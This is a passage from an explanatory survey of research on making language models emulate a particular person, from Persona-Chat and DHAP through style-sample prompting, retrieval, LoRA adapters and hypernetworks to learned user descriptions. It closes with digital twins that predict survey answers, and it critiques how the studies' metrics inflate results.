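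Lin and colleagues grouped the Persona-Chat dialogues by profile, with an average of 8.3 dialogues per profile. To test the model on a dialogue, they adapted it to all the other dialogues with the same profile. Judges rated 300 replies from each system as consistent with the profile (1), neutral (0) or contradictory (−1).

| | Perplexity | BLEU | Consistency, rated by judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation, no profile | 36.75 | 0.64 | |
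| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.96 | 0.90 | 0.038 |
| Profile in the input | 30.42 | 1.00 | 0.011 |
| Meta-learning, then fine-tuning | 41.64 | 0.74 | 0.197 |
| Human replies | | | 0.234 |

The meta-learned model scores close to the humans on consistency. On an automatic version of the same score, it needed only three dialogues to overtake the model that had the profile in its input. But it has the worst perplexity in the table, meaning it gave the replies people actually wrote a lower probability than even an unadapted model did. Lin and colleagues attribute this to perplexity and BLEU being poor guides to human judgement.

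The definition of consistency suggests another explanation. A reply scored 1 only if it contradicted nothing and touched on a listed fact. In one example, the profile includes ultimate frisbee, and the partner asks what the character likes to do. The worker's actual answer, that they had finished college and were looking for a job, counts as neutral. The model's answer, that it likes to play frisbee with friends, scores 1. In another conversation, the character has already said "not really" when asked about playing video games, but the adapted model then says it likes to play them.

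The data also limited what the model could learn. Persona-Chat assigned profiles to workers at random, so dialogues that share a profile mostly came from different people and have a few facts in common but no common style. The method might learn much more from a few conversations that all came from Nadia, but this experiment couldn't show that. Later systems that generate an adapter for each new person also aim to adapt quickly.

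### The person's own replies as the profile

*One Chatbot Per Person* (Ma, Dou and colleagues, 2021) replaced the written profile with the user's message history, because users are too lazy to write a profile, profiles go out of date, and no fixed set of properties suits everybody. A message history has none of these problems. The model extracts an "implicit profile" from it, so called because it is never written out as a list of facts.

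The model, DHAP, uses the history in three ways:

- A Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reads up to 25 of the person's past replies and condenses them into one vector, the general profile.
- A memory stores each old reply under the message it answered. When a new message arrives, the model compares it with the old messages and builds a second profile out of the replies to the most similar ones.
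- At each word, the decoder either generates from the whole vocabulary or copies a word the person has used before. The probability of a word is p(generate) · p(word | generate) + p(copy) · p(word | copy), and the network recalculates the balance every time.

The general profile also affects how the model interprets the incoming message. In Ma and colleagues' example, a programmer would take a post admiring "the new MAC" to be about a laptop, while someone interested in fashion would take it to be about a lipstick.

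DHAP was tested on 300,000 users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, and 315,340 users of Reddit. On Weibo, its BLEU score for single words was 9.3%, against 5.0% for a version of the 2016 Speaker Model, which represents each user as a learned vector. A general-purpose dialogue model reached 7.3% when given users' message histories, so the vector was a poor substitute for the messages. *Learning Implicit User Profiles for Personalized Retrieval-Based Chatbot* (2021) gives a reason: a user vector can't interact directly with the dialogue text, where most of the personal information is. Removing DHAP's general profile lowered BLEU to 7.7%, while removing its memory of similar exchanges lowered it to 8.5%.

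Three annotators compared 100 Weibo replies with the person's history and marked whether each reflected anything personal. They found something personal in 56% of DHAP's replies, 25% of the Speaker Model's and 84% of the real ones. This is closer to measuring resemblance than checking replies against five facts, but a reply can share information with someone's history without sounding like them. The automatic version of the measure counts words in common with the person's past replies. A version of DHAP that could only copy the person's own words got the highest score, 9.3% against 7.0% for the full model, although its BLEU score was little more than half the full model's.

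Ma and colleagues split each user's messages by date, so they tested DHAP on the same people it was trained on. DHAP has no user-specific weights, so it could also take a new person's replies as input, but they did not test it on new people.

*Large Scale Multi-Actor Generative Dialog Modeling* (2020) had already used a simpler form of the same idea. For each turn it had to predict, the model also received earlier turns by the same author from other conversations, each paired with the message it had answered, so Nadia would only need to provide some old chats. These earlier turns were meant to convey the author's personality, tone and vernacular, along with the likely content of a reply.

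## 2022 to 2026: four ways to give a large language model a person

The Speaker Model had to learn English and 74,003 individual speakers from the same tweets. A large language model has already learned from text by millions of people, including nurses, people from Leeds and people who never use capital letters. It can continue a text in any of these styles if the text so far shows which one to use. Nadia's messages therefore only need to show the model which style is closest to hers and how hers differs from it.

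A rough formula separates the two jobs:

P(reply | message, data) = Σₖ P(k | message, data) · P(reply | message, k)

Here k runs over kinds of writer, and "data" is whatever the system has about the target. The formula describes only how a network behaves, since the network contains no list of writers. Selection changes the probability of each kind of writer, while correction changes how that kind of writer replies. Correction matters most when nobody in the training text was much like the target. Training models as assistants makes selection harder because it moves most of the probability to one polite and thorough kind of writer.

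Researchers have used four main methods: describing the person in the prompt, searching the person's records, training an adapter on the person's messages, and training one network that can produce an adapter for anyone.

One example can go through all four. Suppose Nadia's profile has four lines (34, a nurse, moved to Leeds in 2019, has a brother called Tom) and the sample is forty of her texts, about 350 words in total. Three of the texts are about places:

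- "london was fun but i need a lie down till wednesday"
- "toms village has one bus a day, id go feral"
- "can walk to work and still get a curry at midnight, leeds wins"

If a friend asked Nadia whether she prefers big cities or small towns, she would answer "big but not london big". An assistant model with no information about her would probably write a paragraph on the charms of both.

### Describing the person in the prompt

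The simplest prompt contains Nadia's profile, her forty texts, the friend's question and an instruction to answer as her. This method needs very little data from the target and no training. Its drawbacks are that every reply needs a longer prompt and that her messages go to whoever runs the model. The longest prompts include a whole interview transcript and are used to create digital twins.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models copy a writer's style from a few samples. The 400 writers were 150 people from the email archive of the energy company Enron, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 journalists. For each text to be imitated, a model received five random samples by the same author and a short summary of what the new text should say. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote more than 40,000 texts each.

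A classifier then compared each generated text with the author's real one and predicted whether the same person had written both. It predicted a match for 95 to 97% of the news articles and about 96% of the emails, but only 50 to 66% of the Reddit posts and 17 to 21% of the blog posts.

The high scores are less impressive than they look, because models that received only the summary, with no samples, still passed 93 to 94% of the time on news and about 85% on emails. Journalists tend to stick to their subjects, so the classifier could accept a news text largely for its content. On blogs, the samples roughly doubled the pass rate, from a very low base. In another test on the blogs, a classifier named the five most likely authors out of 100. The right blogger was among them for 95.5% of real posts, about 40% of imitations with samples and under 20% of imitations without. Texting a friend is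 surely closer to blogging than to news writing, so the blog results are the ones relevant to Nadia.

Extra samples hardly helped. Wang and colleagues varied the number from two to ten and saw little change, and *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried up to 20 excerpts per author and got the best results with five. This is useful for a newcomer with few messages, but it applies only to style. In Wang and colleagues' test, the summary determined the content, so the experiment couldn't show whether more samples would help a model predict what somebody would say.

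Sawant (2026), in *PersonalBench*, measured how far the samples actually move a model. His main instrument was LUAR, a network trained on Reddit posts to give texts by the same author similar embeddings. He had Qwen 3, an open-weight Chinese model, write posts for 50 bloggers from neutral summaries, with different kinds of information about the blogger:

| What was compared with the blogger's real posts | Similarity |
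|---|---|
| Generated posts, no information about the blogger | 0.484 |
| Generated posts, five sample posts in the prompt | 0.508 |
| Generated posts, a written style profile in the prompt | 0.502 |
| Generated posts, samples plus other bloggers' posts to avoid | 0.494 |
| Real posts by a different blogger | 0.626 |
| Other real posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |

The imitations were less similar to their targets than a random stranger was. They did vary by target, and LUAR distinguished pairs of generated sets for the same target from pairs for different targets about 92% of the time. But even generated posts for different targets had a similarity of 0.858 to one another, far above any human pair. The samples changed the model's style only within a range that was recognisably its own, which shows the pull toward the default. The model was fairly small, with 32 billion weights. Sawant's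 check on a second model covered only ten bloggers, and its imitations also scored below the stranger.

Sawant also found two ways in which such tests inflate a system's score. When he used the first sentence of the real post as the prompt instead of a neutral summary, a second model attributed 50% of the unpersonalised posts to the target author, against 22% with the summary, because the prompt contained the author's own wording. When a model checked each text for a list of the author's traits, texts written from the profile scored highest, at 54%, but the author's own posts scored only 43%. Both the profile and the list came from asking a model to pick out the author's salient features, so a text written to fit the profile would do well on the list.

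Most of the six newer models tested in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, November 2026) had similar trouble. Gupta and Ishihara gave the models, which included Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus and GPT 5.2, samples from 100 Amazon reviewers. They picked reviewers with an unusually consistent style, which should have made the task easier. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors reuse their own. The reviewers with the most consistent samples were the easiest to imitate.

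For Nadia, prompting would probably reproduce the lower case and the missing full stop. The likely failure is an answer such as "ooh tough one, big cities for the buzz but i do love a quiet village", which is typed the way she types but tries to please both sides, as an assistant would. A strong model could do better, because the prompt contains all three texts about places and together they imply the right answer. It could also copy "one bus a day, id go feral", which Nadia did write, but in answer to a different question.

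### Searching the person's records

Forty texts fit in any prompt, but ten years of texts may not, and a prompt that long is slow to process. Retrieval avoids both problems by fetching only the relevant passages. It is only worthwhile for a large archive, but it can use a new message as soon as the program has indexed it.

A search for shared words would find nothing for the friend's question, since none of Nadia's texts contains "city" or "town". An embedding search should find her texts about London, the village and Leeds, because they are related to the question in meaning. If she had joked about moving to a lighthouse after a bad shift, it would return that too, because similarity in meaning doesn't show whether someone was serious.

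Retrieval can make a model worse at imitating a person's voice. In a follow-up test, Wang and colleagues replaced the random samples with samples on the same topic as the text to be written, much as a retrieval system would. The share of texts whose right author appeared in the classifier's top five fell from 69% to 36% on emails, from 35% to 17% on Reddit and from 44% to 22% on blogs. They suggest that samples on a single topic show too narrow a range of an author's habits.

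So the passages that best answer a question are not the best evidence of how someone talks. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, similarly distinguish a user's lasting traits, such as writing to friends in dialect, from what a single request needs, such as the details of a party invitation. They regard retrieval as a tool for the single request. One compromise is to keep a fixed, varied set of Nadia's texts in the prompt for style and add retrieved ones for facts, though Wang and colleagues did not test that mixture.

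### Training an adapter on the person's messages

Prompts and retrieval don't change the model's weights, so they can only select among behaviors the model already has. Fine-tuning can also correct those behaviors. Changing every weight of a large model for each person would be very expensive, so the usual solution is the adapter that Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft in *LoRA* (2021).

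Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W₀. A low-rank adapter leaves W₀ as it is and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, A and B:

h = W₀x + (α/r) · BAx

The rank r is a small number that the developer chooses, and α is a constant that scales the correction. Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. With r = 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, 1/128 as many as W₀.

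A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. The adapter's output therefore depends on only 16 combinations of the input numbers and can change the layer's output in only 16 directions. Such a restricted adapter works only if a simple change to the weights is enough to adapt the model, and Hu and colleagues found that it often is. On standard language tasks, none of which involved imitating a person, adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning, and for GPT-3 a rank of one or two could be enough.

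Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the emulation is initially identical to the unmodified model. The program goes through the target's messages, measures how improbable each one is under the model, and adjusts only A and B. Everything specific to the target comes from these adjustments, so if there are few messages, the emulation stays close to the unmodified model unless the program repeats them so often that the adapter memorises them.

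Adapters need little storage. In a model with 32 layers and two adapted matrices in each, the adapter above would have about 8.4 million weights and take up about 17 megabytes. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would need 354 gigabytes, while 100 complete copies would need 35 terabytes. A server can switch from Nadia to Tom by subtracting Nadia's BA and adding Tom's.

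The hard part of fine-tuning is getting enough text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a comparison of ways to imitate published authors, fine-tuned GPT-4o on the work of 30 living writers, using on average 583 times as many tokens as prompting.

In an early, candid account of fine-tuning on one person, the blogger nostalgebraist describes training a series of models on his own Tumblr blog and running the result as a bot that readers called Frank. The earliest versions used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They resembled him mainly in surface style and in mentioning names and ideas he often wrote about, usually without making sense. Better base models made the bot coherent, but he had also kept adding other people's blogs to the training data, until his own was "a pinch of salt in an ocean" and the bot drifted toward a generic Tumblr voice. In his opinion, a final round of training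 on his blog alone brought his own voice back. He doesn't consider it a clean experiment, because the program also chose each post from about ten candidates, partly by predicted popularity.

*Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a more controlled comparison between an adapter and a prompt. Five volunteers chatted with role-playing characters and produced about 1,000 messages each. The researchers trained one adapter per volunteer on a Qwen model, without a written profile. The training data marked where a volunteer had left a conversation, so the adapter could learn when that person gets bored. A judge then saw held-out conversations, each with a real and a generated next message, and had to pick the real one.

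| | Judge took the generated message for the real one | Resemblance to the person (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.2% | 15.0 |
| Prompt | 18.0% | 55.9 |
| Prompt with a profile | 24.2% | 61.7 |
| Adapter for each person | 56.1% | 77.6 |

An indistinguishable emulation would score 50% in the first column, so the adapters did slightly better than the humans they were copying. For one volunteer the figure was 68%. But a judge can spot a generated message because it reads like a chatbot's, so this column partly measures whether a message sounds human. The second column is more relevant to emulating a specific person, and the adapter's lead is smaller there. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the prompted rows used a different base model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. *IMPersona* and *Individual Turing Test* used judges who knew the target to compare some of these routes.

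A thousand messages is 25 times the forty texts Nadia has supplied. An adapter trained on her texts would quickly pick up the lower case and the short lines, because every text is an example of them. Only one text says anything in favour of a city, and it would barely change the probability of "big" against "small". The model would probably answer something like "big cities probably, more going on", which matches her style and, more or less by luck, her preference. It leaves out London, the only interesting part of her opinion. A developer could also put the texts in the adapted model's prompt, which would help with that.

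### One network that makes an adapter for anyone

Nadia's and Tom's adapters each need their own training run. The 2019 meta-learning work was meant to shorten each run. A hypernetwork, which is a network that generates another network's weights, produces an adapter for a new person without a training run for that person.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, call their version Profile-to-PEFT (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes adapters). It makes an adapter in four steps:

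1. The base model summarises the user's history, and a search adds the records most relevant to the current request. If a written profile already exists, the system uses that.
2. An embedding model turns this text into one list of numbers, e.
3. For each matrix to be adapted, the program joins e to two learned lists, one for the type of matrix (m) and one for its layer (l). The hypernetwork f turns the result into a pair of thin matrices: (A, B) = f([e, E(m), E(l)]).
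4. The program attaches all the pairs to the base model, which then replies.

To train f, the program generates an adapter from each user's earlier history and measures the adapted model's prediction error on that user's later writing. It then adjusts the weights of f to reduce the average error across a large population of users, while the base model stays fixed. f thus learns which features of a profile call for which changes in weights. The Speaker Model had no function that could take a description of a new person and return the numbers that represent them.

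Tan and colleagues used a Qwen model with seven billion weights to compare several methods on the same people, none of whom appeared in the training data. Some tasks involved choosing a category, such as a tag for a film, and others involved writing, such as a headline or a paraphrase in the style of the user's tweets. They scored the writing with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the generated text shares with the real one. They repeated the test on atypical users, whose profiles were least like those in the training data.

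| | Accuracy, random users | Accuracy, atypical users | ROUGE-1, random users | ROUGE-1, atypical users | Time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 50.5% | 53.2% | 0.287 | 0.294 | 32 ms |
| One adapter shared by everybody | 52.2% | 53.6% | 0.295 | 0.295 | 31 ms |
| Two retrieved records in the prompt | 50.7% | 53.4% | 0.301 | 0.319 | 45 ms |
| Profile in the prompt | 56.5% | 56.2% | 0.312 | 0.329 | 67 ms |
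| Whole history in the prompt | 57.5% | 57.5% | 0.310 | 0.334 | 462 ms |
| Adapter trained on the user | 56.8% | 52.8% | 0.301 | 0.305 | 36 ms |
| Adapter from the hypernetwork | 58.0% | 58.1% | 0.322 | 0.326 | 40 ms |

The generated adapter is at or near the top of each column, and it even beat adapters trained directly on the person's own history. Its main advantage is speed, since generating an adapter took 0.57 seconds and training one took about 20. Training the hypernetwork took seven and a half hours, so the method saves time overall after about 1,450 users. For atypical users, putting the whole history in the prompt gave slightly better writing.

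These differences are small, the tasks are very different from conversation, and each user did only one kind of task. The two tests closest to emulation used Reddit posts and essays written in response to an article, with profiles describing each person's demographics and personality. GPT-4o graded the results from 1 to 5. Generated adapters scored 2.21 on the Reddit posts and 2.03 on the essays, while the unmodified model scored 1.71 and 1.86.

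In 2016, Li and colleagues had hoped for a corpus that was both large and varied. In this study, variety mattered much more than size. Using five times as many training users made almost no difference. Drawing them from 50 clusters of similar people instead of 10 raised one classification score for atypical users from about 0.51 to 0.56.

It is less clear how much of the gain is specific to the user. Shuffling the profiles cut accuracy for atypical users from 58.1% to 53.5%, about the level of the unmodified model, and Tan and colleagues cite this as proof that the hypernetwork uses the profiles' content. But their table also has a row for a random user's profile, which cut accuracy only to 57.0%, and the paper doesn't discuss it. If the row's label means what it seems to mean, much of the benefit came from having a plausible profile, whether or not it was the user's own.

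Augenstein and colleagues, at Google, ran a cleaner version of this check. Their system is for phones, which can't run the training needed for an ordinary adapter and respond slowly to long prompts. The phone's own language model reads eight examples of the user's writing and condenses them into one embedding. A small network then reduces the embedding to 16 coefficients for each matrix M that it has to produce. Leaving aside a non-linear step, the result is

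M = c₁M₁ + c₂M₂ + … + c₁₆M₁₆,

where M₁ to M₁₆ are building blocks learned from the whole training population and the coefficients c depend on the user. Everybody's adapter is a different mixture of the same ingredients.

The test users had not been in the training data. With the smaller of the two models and the smaller adapter, replacing a shared adapter with generated ones raised ROUGE-1 from 33.1 to 34.1 on Amazon reviews, from 26.7 to 27.7 on Reddit posts, and from 41.2 to 41.7 on titles of scholarly articles. Scores improved for 77% of reviewers and 79% of Reddit users but only 55% of scholars. Putting the eight examples in the prompt did worse than no personalisation on all three tasks, though this may be due more to the models' small size than to prompting itself. When each reviewer got an adapter made from somebody else's examples, the score fell to 31.9, below the shared adapter,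 so the hypernetwork was using something specific to the user.

The generated adapters made the real posts more probable for only 19% of Reddit users. A version trained with a different method raised that share to 96% but gained less on ROUGE-1, so which system imitates better depends on the measure.

The main limitation, as Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge, is that a generated adapter relies on the new user resembling people in the training population or falling somewhere between them. They expect it to serve an "iconoclastic" user badly, and think only fine-tuning on that person's own data would help much. *PHASE-Tree* (2026), a paper on role-playing characters, already describes generating adapters from profiles as a well-established method.

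For Nadia, this route is nearly instant. Her profile and forty texts become one embedding, and the adapter would probably give her the manner of other young British people who write short, unpunctuated messages. It would answer a question about cities as such people tend to. The Speaker Model made the same kind of guess about Ben, placing him in the UK because he sounded British. Only one of the forty texts mentions the village with one bus a day, and a single embedding for the whole person is poorly suited to storing such a detail.

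### Learning to write the description

All of these systems depend on a good account of the person, and two use a written summary. Until recently, developers got that summary by asking a model for one. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Illinois and Microsoft Research, treats writing the summary as a skill that a model can learn. Michel Galley and Jianfeng Gao worked on both this paper and the 2016 one.

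Their method rests on the fact that a description can look reasonable and still produce the wrong behaviour. They therefore test each description by using it:

1. A model reads a real conversation between a user and an AI assistant and writes a description r. One part covers what the user wanted and the other covers how the user behaves.
2. A second model receives r, plays the user and holds a new conversation with an assistant.
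3. A judge model compares the simulated user with the real one and writes feedback, for example that the simulated user packed several requests into one message.
4. The first model rewrites r using the feedback, and the loop starts again.

Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored how closely simulated users resembled real ones, from 1 to 10, on 700 conversations. With descriptions written by an untrained model with four billion weights (Qwen3.5-4B), the score was 3.41. One round of feedback raised it to 4.93, and ten rounds raised it to 6.10, with little improvement after the sixth. The researchers also labelled 100 pairs of simulations, and GPT-5.4 mini's labels matched theirs on 88.

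The loop is slow because every round requires simulating whole conversations. Mehri and colleagues therefore trained the small model to produce the improved description directly. The resulting model, UserRepGen-4B, scored 4.95 without any feedback, while GPT-5.5, a far more capable model, scored 3.90. Larger untrained models barely beat smaller ones, so the task seems to require something other than general ability.

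Before training, the description of one user's behaviour was "direct and inquisitive", which could fit many people. After training, it specified short factual questions with no background information, comments on the previous answer or small talk. Including what the user doesn't do is useful because a model will otherwise fill any gap with its default behaviour.

These scores mostly measure how well a description reproduces the conversation it came from. To test whether descriptions transfer to other conversations, the researchers took 147 people with at least two conversations each and used a description from one conversation to simulate the person in the other. This worked modestly better than using a random stranger's description, but much worse than using a description taken from the conversation itself. The descriptions did help GPT-5.4 mini recognise people. When it had to pick out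 a person's other conversation from four, it was right 51% of the time using only the trained model's descriptions of behaviour, compared with 44% using the full conversations and 25% expected from guessing.

All the users in this work are talking to AI assistants, and people talk to a chatbot differently than they do to a friend. The researchers also say that nobody should use the system to impersonate the people it simulates. Still, the same loop could in principle run on Nadia's texts to her friends. The program would hide some of her replies, generate its own and compare the two. If the emulation kept ending its messages with a question and she never did, the program would include that in its next description.

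It wouldn't settle the question about cities, however. The instructions for the behaviour part exclude topics and content so that the description will fit any conversation. The description might be that Nadia answers either/or questions in under ten words, picks a side and adds one qualification, which fits "big but not london big" and "small but not toms village small" equally well.

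## 2024 to 2026: predicting what a particular person would answer

Nadia's answer about cities and towns doesn't depend on how she types. Social scientists have separately tested how well a language model predicts a person's answers. They give the model one person's data, have it fill in a questionnaire as that person, and compare its answers with the person's own. They call such a model a digital twin. Some twins hold conversations and then judge them, but most only choose from a list of options, so writing style doesn't affect their results.

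Two large studies of digital twins seem to contradict each other. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported that twins predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves repeated those answers two weeks later. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that twins were barely more accurate than a model with no information about the person.

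### Two hours of talking

Park and colleagues, mainly at Stanford, recruited 1,052 US adults. Each talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked 99 scripted questions and about 80 follow-ups of its own. The script, which sociologists had written for another project, covered life stories, work, health, money, religion, politics and the police. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average, nearly twenty times the length of Nadia's forty texts.

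They then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked Americans' attitudes and circumstances since 1972, and a 44-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They also played five economic games for real money, including one in which they decided how much of a sum to give to someone else. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

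Making a twin required no model training. The program put the whole transcript in the prompt and told the model to predict that person's answers. The first version of the study used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 2026 Park and colleagues revised the paper heavily and rebuilt every twin with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They also tested twins built from each participant's own survey answers, leaving out the question being predicted and, for personality, every item about the same trait.

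Two simpler kinds of twin served as comparisons. One used only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. The other used a short paragraph in which the person described themselves as they might to a stranger.

| Source of the prediction | GSS answers matched | Personality, average error (scale of 1 to 5) | Games, average error (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer, or the sample average | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
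| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Person's own paragraph | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | | 0.24 |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

On an average GSS question, 59.3% of participants gave the most common answer, so a program that always picks that answer does fairly well without any personal data. Adding demographics improved on this by about one percentage point, and adding the participant's paragraph improved on it by less than half a point. One participant's paragraph gives an age and a city, and mentions sport, nature, restaurants and a close family. It is the same kind of profile as the five sentences in Persona-Chat, except that it describes a real person.

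The 75.2% comes from an adapter trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. It can predict a new person's answers, but only to questions that hundreds of other people have already answered. Training the same model on demographics alone gave 62.2%, so most of its success depended on the interviews and survey answers. Without this training, using the interviews and survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

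### What the 85% measured

The widely quoted figure from the first version is a ratio. For each participant, Park and colleagues calculated

normalised accuracy = (share of answers the twin matched) / (share of answers the person repeated).

The averages were 68.85% and 81.25%, which gives 0.85. So the twins got 69% of the answers right, not 85%.

The ratio also makes the achievement look bigger, because even simple methods score well above zero. Twins built from demographics scored 0.71 in the first version. In the revision, always giving the most common answer would score 59.3 / 79.5, or 0.75. The revised paper mostly reports raw percentages instead.

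Peng and colleagues also objected that Park's transcripts are private, so outsiders can't check how much the interview overlaps with the questions the twins had to answer. Some questions did overlap. For example, the interviewer asked whether the participant's mother had a paid job for a year or more during their childhood, which is nearly the same as a GSS question. For the revision, Park and colleagues compared all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and dropped 27 GSS questions, which left 150. If they had kept those 27, the interview twins would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

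Dividing by test-retest agreement, the share of answers that people repeat when asked again, is a sensible idea. It would be unfair to expect a twin to predict an answer that the person gives almost at random. But test-retest agreement isn't a ceiling, because it contains two doses of randomness, one from each sitting. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes/no question with probability p each time. They agree with themselves with probability

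p² + (1 − p)²,

which is 0.82 when p = 0.9. A twin that always gave the usual answer would be right 90% of the time and so beat the person's own record.

Memory has the opposite effect, because people who remember their first answer are more likely to repeat it. Park and colleagues compared their participants with earlier GSS panels, in which the same people answered every two years. The participants' answers in two sittings two weeks apart had an average correlation of 0.81, while the reliability estimated from the panels was 0.73 for the same questions. Park and colleagues suspect that memory explains part of the difference. In any case, none of their twins reached 79.5%.

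### What the model found in the interview

Opus 5.5 also read the transcripts of 200 participants and labelled which survey answers they contained. Participants had stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions, and had stated or implied it for 41.4%. Some implications are close to deductions. For example, someone who has been on disability benefits for 17 years doesn't have a supervisor at work. Others are looser, such as a person's view of the death penalty inferred from a remark that they are liberal on almost everything.

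The share depends heavily on the kind of question. Participants had stated or implied 70% of the facts about their lives and habits, but only 26% of their political attitudes and 24% of their social and moral ones. So the interview twins predicted facts better than the survey twins did. The survey twins did better on attitudes, because a person's view on one moral question is good evidence of their views on others. This fits the four layers of a person, since people who talk at length about their lives reveal many facts but leave many of their opinions to be inferred.

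How a participant spoke hardly affected accuracy. When Park and colleagues replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Removing a random 80% of the interview reduced it to 67.1%, but kept about three quarters of the interview's gain over demographic data. So perhaps a 25-minute interview would give most of that gain, if it covered as wide a range of topics as the full one did.

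Turning the transcript into an embedding removed nearly all its predictive value. A standard classifier matched 61.6% of answers when given an embedding of each interview, averaged over its passages. The same classifier did slightly better with five demographic facts. The embedding was general-purpose and not trained for this task, but the result suggests that systems that represent a person as one list of numbers may lose useful information.

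Of the study's tasks, the economic games come closest to testing judgement in a new situation, and here the personal data didn't help. Twins given an interview and survey answers predicted people's choices slightly less accurately than the sample average did. Nobody had said in the interview how they would play, and Opus 5.5 found some basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Within each game, the correlation between the twins' choices and the participants' was 0.11, compared with 0.44 between people's first and second attempts. The fine-tuned model had the lowest error of any system, 0.24, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

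Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and what they value, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is involved. Predicting Nadia's advice to a friend who wants to quit his job would pose the same difficulty.

### Five hundred answers and 164 new outcomes

Peng and colleagues, mostly at Columbia University, used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans each spent about two and a half hours answering over 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The dataset's creators had already reported that twins reached 72% accuracy on held-out questions, which was 88% of people's agreement with their own answers when asked again. They had not compared these twins with ones built from demographics alone.

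Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or attitudes to hiring by algorithm. They registered the outcomes and main measures in advance, so they couldn't choose the favorable ones afterwards. Each person's twin, GPT-4.1 with all of that person's earlier answers in its prompt, then took part in the same studies.

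They measured accuracy by distance instead of exact matches:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale,

averaged over everyone. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also computed the correlation across people, which for each question measures whether the twins with higher answers belong to the people with higher answers.

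| Twin built from | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Unmodified model, no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Nearly 500 extra answers raised accuracy by 0.002, which is not statistically significant. They also raised the correlation to 0.20, which is still weak. Even the model with no personal data got a small correlation, because different participants saw different versions of some questions.

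Peng and colleagues use an example to show how the correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate how much they feel a lack of control, and one answers 2 out of 7 and the other 4. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built from the full data might answer 3 and 5. Either way, each twin is one point off and the accuracy is 0.833, but the twins built from the full data put the two people in the right order. The real results for that question were similar, with the full data raising the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

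Which number matters depends on what the twin is for. A company that wants to find its keenest customers needs to rank them correctly, so it can use the second pair of twins. An emulation of Nadia has to give her actual answer, so it fails if it is consistently one point off, even if her friends' emulations are off by the same amount. A twin can also score high accuracy by staying near the middle of every scale, so its accuracy means little until it is compared with the model's score without the person's data.

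### Measuring the pull toward the default

A twin with no personal data gives the model's default answers, so it can be used to measure how strongly other twins are pulled toward that default. Peng and colleagues put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated average distances. The full twins, built from 500 answers per person, were 0.252 from the people they represented, 0.175 from the default, and 0.132 from the twins built from demographics. The 500 answers had moved the twins away from the default, but they were still closer to it than to the people they represented.

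The full twins' answers were also less spread out than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. This is a problem for anyone who uses twins in place of a survey sample, since the sample will look more uniform than the public. It is less clearly a fault when predicting one person, because sensible predictions from limited information fall closer to the average than people's actual answers do. In Park's data, a conventional statistical model had about the same spread as the best twins. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that adjusting twins' answers afterwards to match the human distribution lowered their correlations with individual people's answers.

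Peng and colleagues list five distortions in total:

- Insufficient individuation, which is the pull toward the default.
- Stereotyping: the full twins were closer to what demographics alone would predict than to the person.
- Representation bias: twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
- Ideological bias: twins trusted other people more than their humans did, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and minded hiring by algorithm and targeted advertising less.
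- Hyper-rationality: twins had near-perfect knowledge on factual questions and made fewer of the usual human errors of reasoning.

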